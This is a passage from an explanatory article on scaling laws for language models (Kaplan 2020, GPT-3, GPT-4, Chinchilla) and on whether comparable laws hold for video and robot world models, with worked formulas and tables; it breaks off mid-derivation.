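# Scaling laws for language models and whether they hold for world models

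## What a scaling law is and what a world model is

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a machine-learning model's error from its size, the amount of data it trains on and the computing power the training uses. The best-known examples date from 2020 and describe language models, which predict the next piece of a text. A world model predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. For example, a world model can take a robot's camera image and a command to its arm and predict the next image.

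Scaling laws for language models let forecasters estimate what a ten times larger training run would achieve before anyone had paid for it. If world models follow similar laws, forecasters can make the same kind of estimate for robots, driving and simulation. Otherwise, they have little more than past demonstrations to go on.

### Loss, parameters, data and compute

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a tokenizer cuts a text into. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss measures the model's prediction error. For language, it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text and measured in nats. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model gave that token a probability of one half, 2.30 nats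 if it gave one tenth, and zero if it was certain. Training reduces the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network.

Three quantities describe the scale of a training run: the number of parameters N, the amount of training data D (in tokens, for language) and the training compute C, counted in floating-point operations or FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications. For transformers, the network design behind most language models, a simple approximation links them:

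C = 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated training compute by counting operations. When a token passes through a network with N parameters, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, for a total of about 2N operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. For Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, that is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²), or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs.

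The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The omitted part grows with the length of the input, but it matters little for text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in detail for six model sizes and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla.

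Images need more care because a single frame can take up hundreds of tokens. Some world-model researchers keep 6ND, while others count every operation. They also define D differently. Some count tokens and others count short video clips, with or without repeats, so two studies that plot loss "against data" may have different quantities on the horizontal axis.

### The power law and its floor

A power law is a relation of the form y = a·x^b, where the exponent b determines by what factor y changes when x is multiplied by a given number. Most scaling laws add a constant:

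L = E + A·x^(−α)

Here L is the loss, x is N, D or C, and E, A and α are fitted constants. E is the floor, the loss that the curve approaches as x grows. A sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and α sets how fast it falls. Scaling can remove only the part above the floor, L − E, which is called the excess loss. Even an ideal predictor of language could not predict every next word, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify the floor with that predictor's loss, which is the entropy of natural text.

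A fit from Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, serves as an example. They trained video models of 11 sizes on dashboard footage, showed each the same amount of it, and obtained L = 0.0595 + 0.1041·N^(−0.2125), with N in millions of parameters. Putting round numbers into their equation gives:

| Parameters | Excess loss | Loss | Fall in loss from the row above |
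|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0638 | 0.1233 | |
| 100 million | 0.0391 | 0.0986 | 20% |
| 1 billion | 0.0240 | 0.0835 | 15% |
| 10 billion | 0.0147 | 0.0742 | 11% |

Each tenfold increase in size removes the same share of the excess loss, about 39%. The total loss falls by less each time because the floor makes up a growing share of it. The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest model in the fit had 1.1 billion parameters.

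Researchers nearly always plot such results on logarithmic axes, where equal steps to the right multiply x by the same factor. A pure power law is then a straight line with slope −α, because log L = log A − α·log x. A power law with a floor bends and levels off towards E, and only the excess loss follows a straight line. Researchers can't observe E directly, so they estimate it from the same points as A and α, and an error in E causes an error in α. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, fitted the loss of their video models once against model size and once against compute, and got floors of 1.01 and 0.95 nats per token for the same data.

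The floor also makes exponents hard to compare. Kaplan and colleagues fitted language models without a floor and found an exponent of 0.076 for model size, so doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95. The driving exponent of 0.2125 is almost three times as large, but it applies only to the loss above the floor. At one billion parameters, doubling the size of the driving model lowers its total loss by about 4%, slightly less than the roughly 5% for language models.

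When x is compute, the same budget can train a large model briefly or a small one for a long time. A law in C normally describes the compute-optimal frontier, which is the lowest loss that any of the model sizes tried has reached at each budget.

### A trend is weaker than a law

Many papers report that a larger model did better than a smaller one. According to *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), research on robots and game-playing agents usually compares the scores of a few model sizes on some task and concludes that "bigger is better". This is a trend, which predicts that a larger model will do better but not by how much, so even a tiny improvement is consistent with it.

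A scaling law predicts a specific loss, rather than only that loss will fall as models grow. In the driving study, the 135-million-parameter model had a loss of 0.0967. For the 447-million-parameter model, the fitted equation gives 0.0880, and the measured loss was 0.0886. This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the larger model was one of the points used to fit the equation. A harder check is an extrapolation test, which fits the law to small runs and compares its prediction with the result of a larger run left out of the fit.

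One paper can make both kinds of claim. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) fits an equation that predicts a robot world model's error from its training compute. It also reports downstream performance, which is success at the tasks people use the model for. On a real robot arm, success rates mostly rise with model size (60% at grasping with 4 billion parameters, 67% with 8 billion), but the paper gives no equation for them. In simulation, it fits a power law in compute to the results of simple reaching tasks. These findings don't show that success on the real arm is as predictable as prediction error or results in simulation.

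The word "law" overstates how firmly these relationships are established. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written for physicists, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) warn that the exponents are not necessarily universal and can change with how researchers preprocess the data. The form of the equation may also be an artefact of considering too few alternatives when fitting the data. They still think the laws are useful for estimating the return on a larger model or more data, which is the use that matters to forecasters.

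### What counts as a world model

The technical meaning of "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act for reward. An agent's action changes the state of the environment, which is everything true of the environment at that moment. The agent never sees the whole state and bases its next action on an observation, such as a camera frame. A world model learns how the environment behaves. *Compression Forcing* (2026), a paper on world models that work with pixels, gives the standard definition of this task as estimating p(oₜ₊₁ | o≤ₜ, a≤ₜ), the probability of each possible next observation given all observations o and actions a so far.

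*World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists three properties that separate a world model from a predictor in general. First, it takes actions as input, so one can ask what would happen if a car turned left instead of right. Second, it supports rollouts, which are multi-step predictions in which the model's own outputs go back in as inputs, although errors build up along the way. Third, its predictions are used to make decisions. This last property concerns the user more than the model, and scaling studies do not always check it. Pearce and colleagues, for example, fitted their scaling laws to training loss, not to any agent's performance.

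A policy, which outputs the next action, is one of three things that are easy to confuse with a world model. The most common way to train a policy from recordings is behaviour cloning, which trains the model to predict the action that a human demonstrator took. Pearce and colleagues trained both world models and behaviour-cloning policies on the same recordings of a video game. In one of their designs, the two tasks differed only in whether the transformer had to predict image tokens or action tokens. A policy can be good without explicitly predicting the consequences of its actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes this point about systems that choose actions by conditioning on a desired reward. A world model can be used to act only if someone adds a method for choosing actions. Zholus and colleagues use a search program that tries many action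 sequences inside the model and picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to an image of the goal.

A video generator that doesn't take actions as input is closer to a world model. Besnier and colleagues write that driving-video models become world models when they learn to predict how the surroundings react to the car's own actions. By that standard, the models used for the table above are not world models, because they received an opening frame but no steering or speed. The team added control over the car's path later, in a further round of training. Their scaling law is good evidence about predicting driving video, but it applies to world models only if the same pattern holds when actions are added, which seems plausible but is a separate claim.

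The third case is the representation of the world that a language model may form internally. A network that learns to continue descriptions of a chess game or a city might come to represent the board or the streets, and some researchers call that representation a world model too. Zidan and colleagues' overview separates these implicit representations from models that predict the future of the physical world. The distinction matters for scaling because a language model's loss measures errors in predicting the next token, so a scaling law for that loss does not give the accuracy of the internal representation.

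### Three ways to build one

The world models in scaling studies come mainly in three designs, which differ in what they predict.

Image-token prediction is closest to language modeling. Pearce and colleagues used a tokenizer to turn each frame of the game into 256 or 540 whole numbers, and a transformer predicted those numbers in order, with the player's controller inputs placed between the frames. The loss is cross-entropy, as it is for text.

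To train a video diffusion model, the program mixes a real clip with random noise in some proportion and gives the network the mixture. In the variant that Besnier and colleagues use, the network predicts the difference between the clip and the noise, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate video, the program starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps until a clip appears. Their models generate 25 frames together this way, whereas an image-token model would generate them token by token.

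In feature prediction, a world model predicts numerical features of the next frame instead of the picture itself. A network called an encoder turns each frame into features, and the model predicts the next frame's features from past features and actions. Researchers call this a latent world model. Zholus and colleagues kept their encoder fixed and scored the model by the average absolute difference between predicted and actual features. They trained a decoder to turn features back into pictures only so that people could look at the predictions. A latent world model can plan in a scene without reproducing every detail of it, but its loss is meaningful only relative to its encoder, because a different encoder would change the scale of the errors.

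The loss therefore has different units in the three designs, so comparing a driving model's loss of 0.08 with a language model's loss in nats does not show which model predicts better.

### Renderers, simulators and planners

The term is used even more loosely outside these studies. In *What are AI ‘world models’*, a report for the South China Morning Post, Chang (2026) found "little consensus" on what a world model should ultimately look like. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs, a company that builds models of three-dimensional spaces, classifies the systems by their output.

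Renderers output pixels for people to look at. Google's Genie 3 is a renderer that generates frames in real time as a user moves through a scene. Simulators output state, meaning geometry and physics that a program can compute with. World Labs classes its own product Marble as a simulator because Marble produces collision meshes, the solid surfaces that a physics engine needs, as well as a visible scene. Planners output actions. They include models that turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements.

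The scheme shows the range of systems called world models, but it does not fully match the definition above. Its planners include systems that other researchers would call policies. The essay also argues that simulators are the most consequential of the three, a conclusion in which the company has a commercial interest because it sells one.

The scaling studies cover only part of this scheme. The game and driving models are renderers, or close to it. The robot model of Zholus and colleagues fits no category well, since it outputs features that are neither pixels nor geometry, and it becomes a planner only when combined with a search procedure. None of the three outputs explicit geometry, so their scaling laws can't be applied directly to simulators. Data may be the tighter limit for simulators anyway. World Labs says the supply of three-dimensional scenes with physical annotations is orders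 of magnitude smaller than that of internet video.

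## The 2020 experiments on language models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, released their study of language models in January 2020. Other researchers had already fitted power laws to the errors of neural networks, but Kaplan and colleagues tested a much wider range of model sizes. They also treated compute as a budget to divide between a larger model and longer training.

### Earlier work on data and model size

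In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu measured how quickly error falls as training data grows. They tested four tasks: translating German into English, predicting the next word or character of a text, classifying images, and transcribing speech. For each task, they shuffled the data, took subsets that were each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the model that did best on each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics processor time.

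On very small subsets, the models did little better than guessing. On larger ones, error fell as a power law on all four tasks, with exponents of about 0.07 for predicting words, 0.09 for characters, 0.13 for translation and 0.3 for speech and images. Earlier theory mostly predicted 0.5 or 1. At an exponent of 0.07, halving the loss takes about 20,000 times as much text.

Better network designs lowered the error but did not change the exponent. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and a different training algorithm cut the error of the character models by about 5% at every data size. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had not yet found anything that changed the exponent.

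Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together, on six image datasets and three text datasets. The core of their equation is a sum:

error = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

If the data stays fixed while the model grows, the error levels off at a value set by the data term. If the model stays fixed while the data grows, the model term sets that value. To test extrapolation, they fitted the equation to small runs on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, using models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and at most an eighth of the images. Its predictions for the larger runs were off by 4.5% on average. In a similar test on a collection of Wikipedia articles, the average deviation was 0.5%.

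Rosenfeld and colleagues outlined how to find the combination of N and D that reaches a given error with the least compute. But they did not test this method with training runs, and their largest language model had only 41 million parameters and about 100 million words of training data.

### What Kaplan and colleagues trained

The training text was WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages linked on Reddit with at least three more upvotes than downvotes. It contained about 23 billion tokens, and the team set aside 660 million of them for testing. They also measured the loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text.

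The transformers ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion. The experiments also varied the number of layers, their width, the length of the input and the batch size, which is the number of tokens a model processes for each update of its parameters. Most other settings stayed the same. A standard run made 250,000 updates with about 524,000 tokens each, so it went through the full training set nearly six times. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, rose for the first 3,000 updates and then fell to zero.

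Kaplan and colleagues left the embeddings out of N, a choice that had consequences later. The embeddings are the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers. A network with 2 layers of width 128 has about 390,000 parameters by their count, but its token table alone holds another 6.4 million. For their largest models, the table adds only about 5%. They had a good reason for this choice, because networks of different depths fell on a single curve only when they excluded the embeddings.

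With parameters counted this way, the shape of the network had little effect on the loss at a fixed N, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Only networks with a single layer or extreme proportions departed clearly from the trend.

The type of network mattered more. The team also trained LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of the input but fell behind on later ones, where the network has more earlier text to use.

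The results also carried over to other kinds of text. The loss on books or Wikipedia was higher than on WebText2, a collection of web pages popular on Reddit, but the gap stayed nearly constant as the models grew and the losses fell. This makes the law more useful for forecasting.

### The three separate laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one power law for each quantity, in conditions where the other two were not holding the model back:

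L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

They fitted the law in N to models trained on the full text almost to convergence, the point where further training stops helping. For the law in D, they trained one large network on subsets of the text and stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling. The law in C describes the compute-optimal frontier, which is the lowest loss reachable with each amount of compute. C is measured in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs each) and corrected for the compute that large batches waste. Without that correction, the exponent was 0.057.

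The large constants have no deeper meaning. For example, 8.8 × 10¹³ is the number of parameters at which the fitted loss would be exactly one nat, and a different tokenizer would change it. The exponents are what a forecaster needs:

| Quantity | Exponent | Tenfold increase multiplies the loss by | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 0.84 | about 9,000 times |
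| Data | 0.095 | 0.80 | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 0.89 | about 1,000,000 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. If the loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), halving it requires multiplying C by 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

The laws held over about eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and more than two in data. A power law also fitted the results visibly better than a logarithmic curve. Kaplan and colleagues did not run a systematic extrapolation test like the one on ImageNet, but they left a few runs out of the fits, including networks with one layer and the largest models that had not finished training, and reported that the trend extrapolated well in both directions. This is some evidence that the laws extrapolate, though most of the agreement is with the data used to fit the curves.

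### Model size and data together

The separate laws assume that only one thing is scarce. To cover the other cases, Kaplan and colleagues combined N and D in one equation:

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D₀/D]^α_D

Here N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants, and α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data. They chose the form to meet three requirements. A change of tokenizer should only rescale the loss. The equation should reduce to the law in N when data is unlimited, and to the law in D when model size is unlimited. The penalty for limited data should shrink in proportion to 1/D when D is large, as statistical noise often does. They acknowledged much weaker grounds for this last requirement and relied mainly on the quality of the fit.

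The joint fit gave α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N₀ = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D₀ = 1.8 × 10¹³. Under this fit, with unlimited text, increasing a model from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss from 2.76 to 2.32 nats. With only 100 million tokens of text, the same increase lowers it from 3.51 to 3.48. The larger model overfits, meaning it learns peculiarities of its training text that do not help on new text.

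How much a model overfits depends on the ratio N^0.74/D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the dataset. A model eight times as large therefore needs only about five times as much data to avoid a penalty. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model needs roughly 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens. For a billion parameters, that is about 23 billion tokens, almost exactly as many as they had. The equation did not fit the results from their smallest dataset, of about 22 million tokens, which a model had seen in full after 40 updates.

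This equation has no floor, and it puts N and D inside the same bracket, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues added separate terms for them. Later work on language models mostly used separate terms, but which form is better is still an open question. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) report in *Skaling* that the additive form misjudges the loss when data is very scarce or very plentiful for the size of the model. They restored a link between N and D with one extra exponent, which cut the average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

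### How to divide a compute budget

To find the best way to divide a fixed budget between model size and training time, Kaplan and colleagues needed to know how the loss falls during training, as well as where it ends up. They fitted the learning curves with

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

where S is the number of updates, adjusted to what the run would have needed with very large batches. The size term, with N in it, is the loss the model would reach after unlimited training on unlimited text. The training term, with S in it, is the extra loss from stopping early. Doubling N reduces the size term by only 5%, while doubling S reduces the training term by 41%.

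Training with larger batches takes fewer updates, but above a critical batch size most of the additional computation is wasted. Kaplan and colleagues found that this critical size depends on the loss, not directly on the size of the model, and doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%.

The best division follows in a few steps. A run processes B·S tokens, where B is the batch size, so its compute is C = 6NBS. If C is fixed, a larger model gets fewer updates. The size term falls and the training term rises, and the loss is lowest where a small change in N moves them by equal and opposite amounts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

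0.077 × size term = 0.76 × training term

At the best model size, the training term is about a tenth of the size term, so the most efficient run stops while its loss is still about 10% above what the model could eventually reach.

Because this ratio is the same for every budget, both terms shrink in proportion to the loss. To reach a lower loss L, the number of parameters has to grow as L^(−1/0.077), the number of updates as L^(−1/0.76) and the batch size as L^(−1/0.21). Multiplying the three gives the compute:

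C ∝ L^−(13.0 + 1.3 + 4.8) = L^(−19.1)

The loss therefore falls as C^(−0.052), and the best model size grows as C^(13.0/19.1), or C^0.68. The paper puts this prediction at 0.71, presumably from unrounded values. Kaplan and colleagues also looked up which model size had the lowest loss at each budget in their actual runs, and fitted

N ∝ C^0.73

The close match suggests that the algebra is correct, but both numbers come from the same training runs, so a flaw in those runs would affect both.

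Since compute is proportional to N times the number of tokens processed, the tokens grow as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.4 times larger and see 1.9 times as many tokens. With a billion times the compute, it should be almost 4 million times larger and see about 270 times as many tokens. Most of the additional tokens should go into larger batches, so the number of updates hardly grows.

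This looks odd next to the separate laws, where data has the higher exponent. The equation for learning curves suggests an explanation. The exponent of 0.095 describes a model that rereads a limited amount of text until it stops improving, whereas the allocation depends on the exponent of 0.76 for further training on plentiful text. With such a high exponent, most of the benefit comes early in the run. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points instead to the compute that additional data uses, but that can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the model uses just as much.

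Larger models also learned more from each token, and the largest needed almost 100 times fewer tokens than the smallest to reach the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues compared their recipe with the usual practice, which they took to be training until the loss is within 2% of its final value. For the same loss, their recipe used a model 2.7 times larger, about an eighth as many updates and 65% less compute. Training a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size took at most 20% more compute.

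The rule leads to very large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts it to N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73, where N is the number of parameters and C is training compute in FLOPs. For Chinchilla's compute budget, this gives about 810 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Chinchilla was less than a tenth of that size and was trained on about twelve times as many tokens, because Hoffmann and colleagues had concluded in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally.

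### Why such small exponents mattered

Halving the loss takes a million times more compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay on the returns to AI training, describes the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. The essay argues that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable when its compute requirement grows this fast.

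The predictability was valuable in itself. A new network design might not work, but a laboratory could now estimate in advance how much a larger training run would reduce the loss. It could also stop worrying about the exact shape of the network.

Forethought argues that the laws impressed people such as Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, because a large company could pay for training runs thousands of times larger than any before, and the possible benefits were worth far more than the cost. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before. According to the 2020 law, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 19%, yet users could easily tell these models apart.

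This is partly because the loss is a logarithm. Suppose ten times the compute lowers it from 3.0 to 2.67 nats. The typical probability the model gives to the correct next token (its geometric mean) then rises from 5.0% to 6.9%. The gain is modest for one token but compounds over many, so the model gives a passage of 100 tokens a probability about 10¹⁴ times higher than before.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the loss's distance from its floor would be a more meaningful measure than the loss itself, and that even a small reduction in it might greatly improve quality. If the floor were 1.7 nats, the step from 3.0 to 2.67 would remove a quarter of the excess loss, although the total falls by only 11%.

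These results don't show that a lower loss makes a model more useful. Kaplan and colleagues said researchers should check whether improvements in loss carry over to actual language tasks. They thought smooth progress in the loss might hide abrupt changes in ability, much as one can't tell from steady economic growth which technologies produce it.

### Where the laws break down

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the loss levelling off in their runs, but they found that their laws contradict each other at a larger scale.

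The contradiction arises because data grows slowly with compute. Under the allocation rule, the number of tokens grows roughly as C^0.26, and the law in D implies that loss can then fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). The law in C predicts that loss falls as C^(−0.05), so above some budget it predicts a lower loss than the law in D allows.

They calculated that the two lines cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOPs), with roughly a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats. That is only about one and a half times the compute used to train Chinchilla two years later. Small errors in the exponents could move the crossing by a factor of ten in either direction.

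The laws must fail at or before this point. Kaplan and colleagues also conjectured that the crossing might mark where transformers have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy of language. This conjecture depends on the allocation rule. If data grew as C^0.5, as the 2022 correction recommends, then under the law in D the loss could fall as C^(−0.048). This is almost the same as the law in C, so the contradiction nearly disappears.

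### The paper's other caveats

Kaplan and colleagues listed several weaknesses in their own work. They did not trust their formula for the critical batch size far outside the range they had tested. They had barely studied small datasets and had not tuned the methods that reduce overfitting. Their compute estimate leaves out part of attention, which could distort the results for very long inputs. They might also have missed a setting that affects how the loss scales.

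One item on the list, the learning rate, could directly affect the allocation rule. A short run may tolerate a higher learning rate than a long one, but the 2020 experiments did not test higher rates on short runs. If short runs were badly tuned, the comparison between model sizes at a given budget would be unreliable. How parameters were counted also mattered. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) describes a simulation that starts from the 2022 equation, leaves out embeddings and uses only small models. The simulation produces an exponent close to 0.73.

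The most basic caveat was that nobody could derive the scaling laws from a theory, so it was hard to say when to trust them. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature without describing individual molecules. Physicists, however, can derive the gas law from the behaviour of molecules.

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) explained why the exponents were puzzling. For a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, error typically falls with dataset size D as D^(−1/2) or D^(−1), much faster than in the experiments. He then built a toy learner that memorizes every item it sees and makes mistakes only on new ones. If a few items are common and a great many are rare, as with words, the learner's error falls as a power law whose exponent can be very small, because it keeps meeting rare items for the first time.

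In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from two measurable properties of a text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much easier the next token becomes to predict as the context gets longer. Their formula has no adjustable parameters, and it matched the exponents of models they trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles. It applies only when data is the limit, so the laws for model size and compute, which Kaplan and colleagues found "especially mysterious", need a separate explanation.

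It is also unclear how much the scaling laws depend on language. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on networks of connected points. They found scaling laws even when the correlations in the data followed no power law. This is evidence against the view that the laws merely reflect a power law already present in text, and it makes similar laws for other kinds of data more plausible.

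In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the joint equation for N and D might also describe other generative models. They called this a conjecture because they did not know which of their results depended on the structure of language and which were universal. They proposed tests on images, audio and video, which Henighan and colleagues began the same year.

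## How the 2020 result moved the field and was corrected in 2022

The 2020 paper predicted how far the loss would fall with more compute and gave a rule for dividing that compute between a larger model and more text. OpenAI used both within months. The prediction has held up well, but the rule was badly wrong, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind replaced it in 2022.

### GPT-3 and the race to more parameters

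OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after the scaling paper. The model had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Training it on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 3.15 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 270 times as much compute as a full run of the largest model in the scaling study. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), plots loss against compute for 14 models, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and reports that loss follows a power law.

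The law also influenced GPT-3's size. OpenAI's team wrote that, because of the 2020 analysis, they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. The 2020 equations give two different answers for how to split compute between parameters and tokens. At GPT-3's budget, the joint equation for N and D has its lowest loss at about 171 billion parameters and 308 billion tokens, almost exactly what OpenAI trained. The rule N ∝ C^0.73, which the scaling paper emphasized, gives about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The match with the joint equation could be chance, but GPT-3 was much smaller and trained on far more tokens than the emphasized rule recommended.

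Other laboratories then built larger models on about the same amount of text, as figures collected by Hoffmann and colleagues show:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
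| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this both to the 2020 law and to GPT-3's training setup, which others copied. The copying seems to have mattered a good deal. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Under the 2020 rule, it should have been 2.1 times larger than GPT-3 and trained on 1.3 times as many tokens. It was actually three times larger and trained on 10% fewer tokens.

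Training compute was already growing rapidly before the 2020 scaling law. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, Phillip Isola showed an OpenAI chart, ending in 2018, in which the compute used for the largest training runs doubled about every three months. GPT-3's abilities also contributed to later growth. The model could pick up new tasks from a few examples, which the loss curve alone had not shown. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

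The 2020 scaling law let laboratories estimate how much a very large training run would improve a model before paying for it. It also implied that most additional compute should go to making models larger.

### Designing GPT-4 at small scale

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how scaling laws changed OpenAI's work. OpenAI could not feasibly do extensive tuning on a model as large as GPT-4, so it devoted much of the project to methods that behave the same way at every scale. The team could then test its choices on small models.

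To check this, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss in advance. The team trained a series of smaller models with the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

L(C) = a·C^b + c

where c is the floor and b is negative. They measured the loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. They made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results, and it was highly accurate.

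The GPT-4 prediction tested extrapolation over a factor of 10,000 in compute, which makes it much stronger evidence than the fit of the 2020 curves to their own data. But it covers only one developer and one kind of text, and outsiders can't repeat the fit because OpenAI plotted compute only relative to GPT-4's. The report also says that OpenAI used smaller models to predict "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance. One was success on a set of 23 programming problems, which is a small part of what GPT-4 could do.

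According to Isola, many companies now compare designs at several small scales, extrapolate a curve for each, and train only the most promising one at full size. They reject a design that performs best at small scale if its curve is flatter. He also describes scaling laws as a large part of the philosophy of OpenAI and of Anthropic, which members of the 2020 team later founded. Isola is an outside observer, but OpenAI's own description agrees with his account of how companies choose designs.

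Forecasters outside the laboratories extrapolated the growth in training compute and used the same curves to convert it into expected performance. Sevilla and Roldán at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute of frontier models grows four to five times a year, a figure that *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still cites. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, the 2020 exponent of 0.05 implies that loss falls by about 7% a year. The forecast assumes that laboratories keep using their compute about as efficiently as before. That assumption proved weak in 2022, when they learned to use it much more efficiently.

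### Three estimates of the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues considered a laboratory that knows how many chips it has and for how long, and can train its largest model only once. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, whereas many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million. They then used three methods to estimate the best division of compute between model size and training data.

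In the first method, the team trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they found the run with the lowest loss. These runs form the compute-optimal frontier, and the team fitted power laws to their model sizes and token counts. The best model size and number of tokens both grew as C^0.50, where C is compute.

For the second method, they fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget, they trained models of many sizes, giving each just enough text to use up the budget. Final loss first falls and then rises as model size increases, because the smallest models can't learn much from their text and the largest see too little of it. The team fitted a parabola to each of these equal-compute (or "IsoFLOP") curves and took its lowest point as the best size. The exponents were 0.49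 for size and 0.51 for tokens. The parabola is a convenience, since the two sides of the curve need not be equally steep. In a 2026 paper cited by *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), Czech and colleagues report that using a parabola introduces systematic biases.

The third method fits one equation to the final losses of all the runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor. The second term is the penalty for having a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for training it on a limited amount of text. The additive form resembles the one Rosenfeld and colleagues had used in 2019. The published fit was

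L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The best split follows from the equation with a little calculus. Since C = 6ND, a model with N parameters sees D = C/(6N) tokens. Substituting this for D leaves the loss as a function of N alone:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

In other words, a 1% increase in parameters and a 1% increase in tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. If one of them did more, it would pay to shift compute towards it. Solving for N and D gives

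N = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

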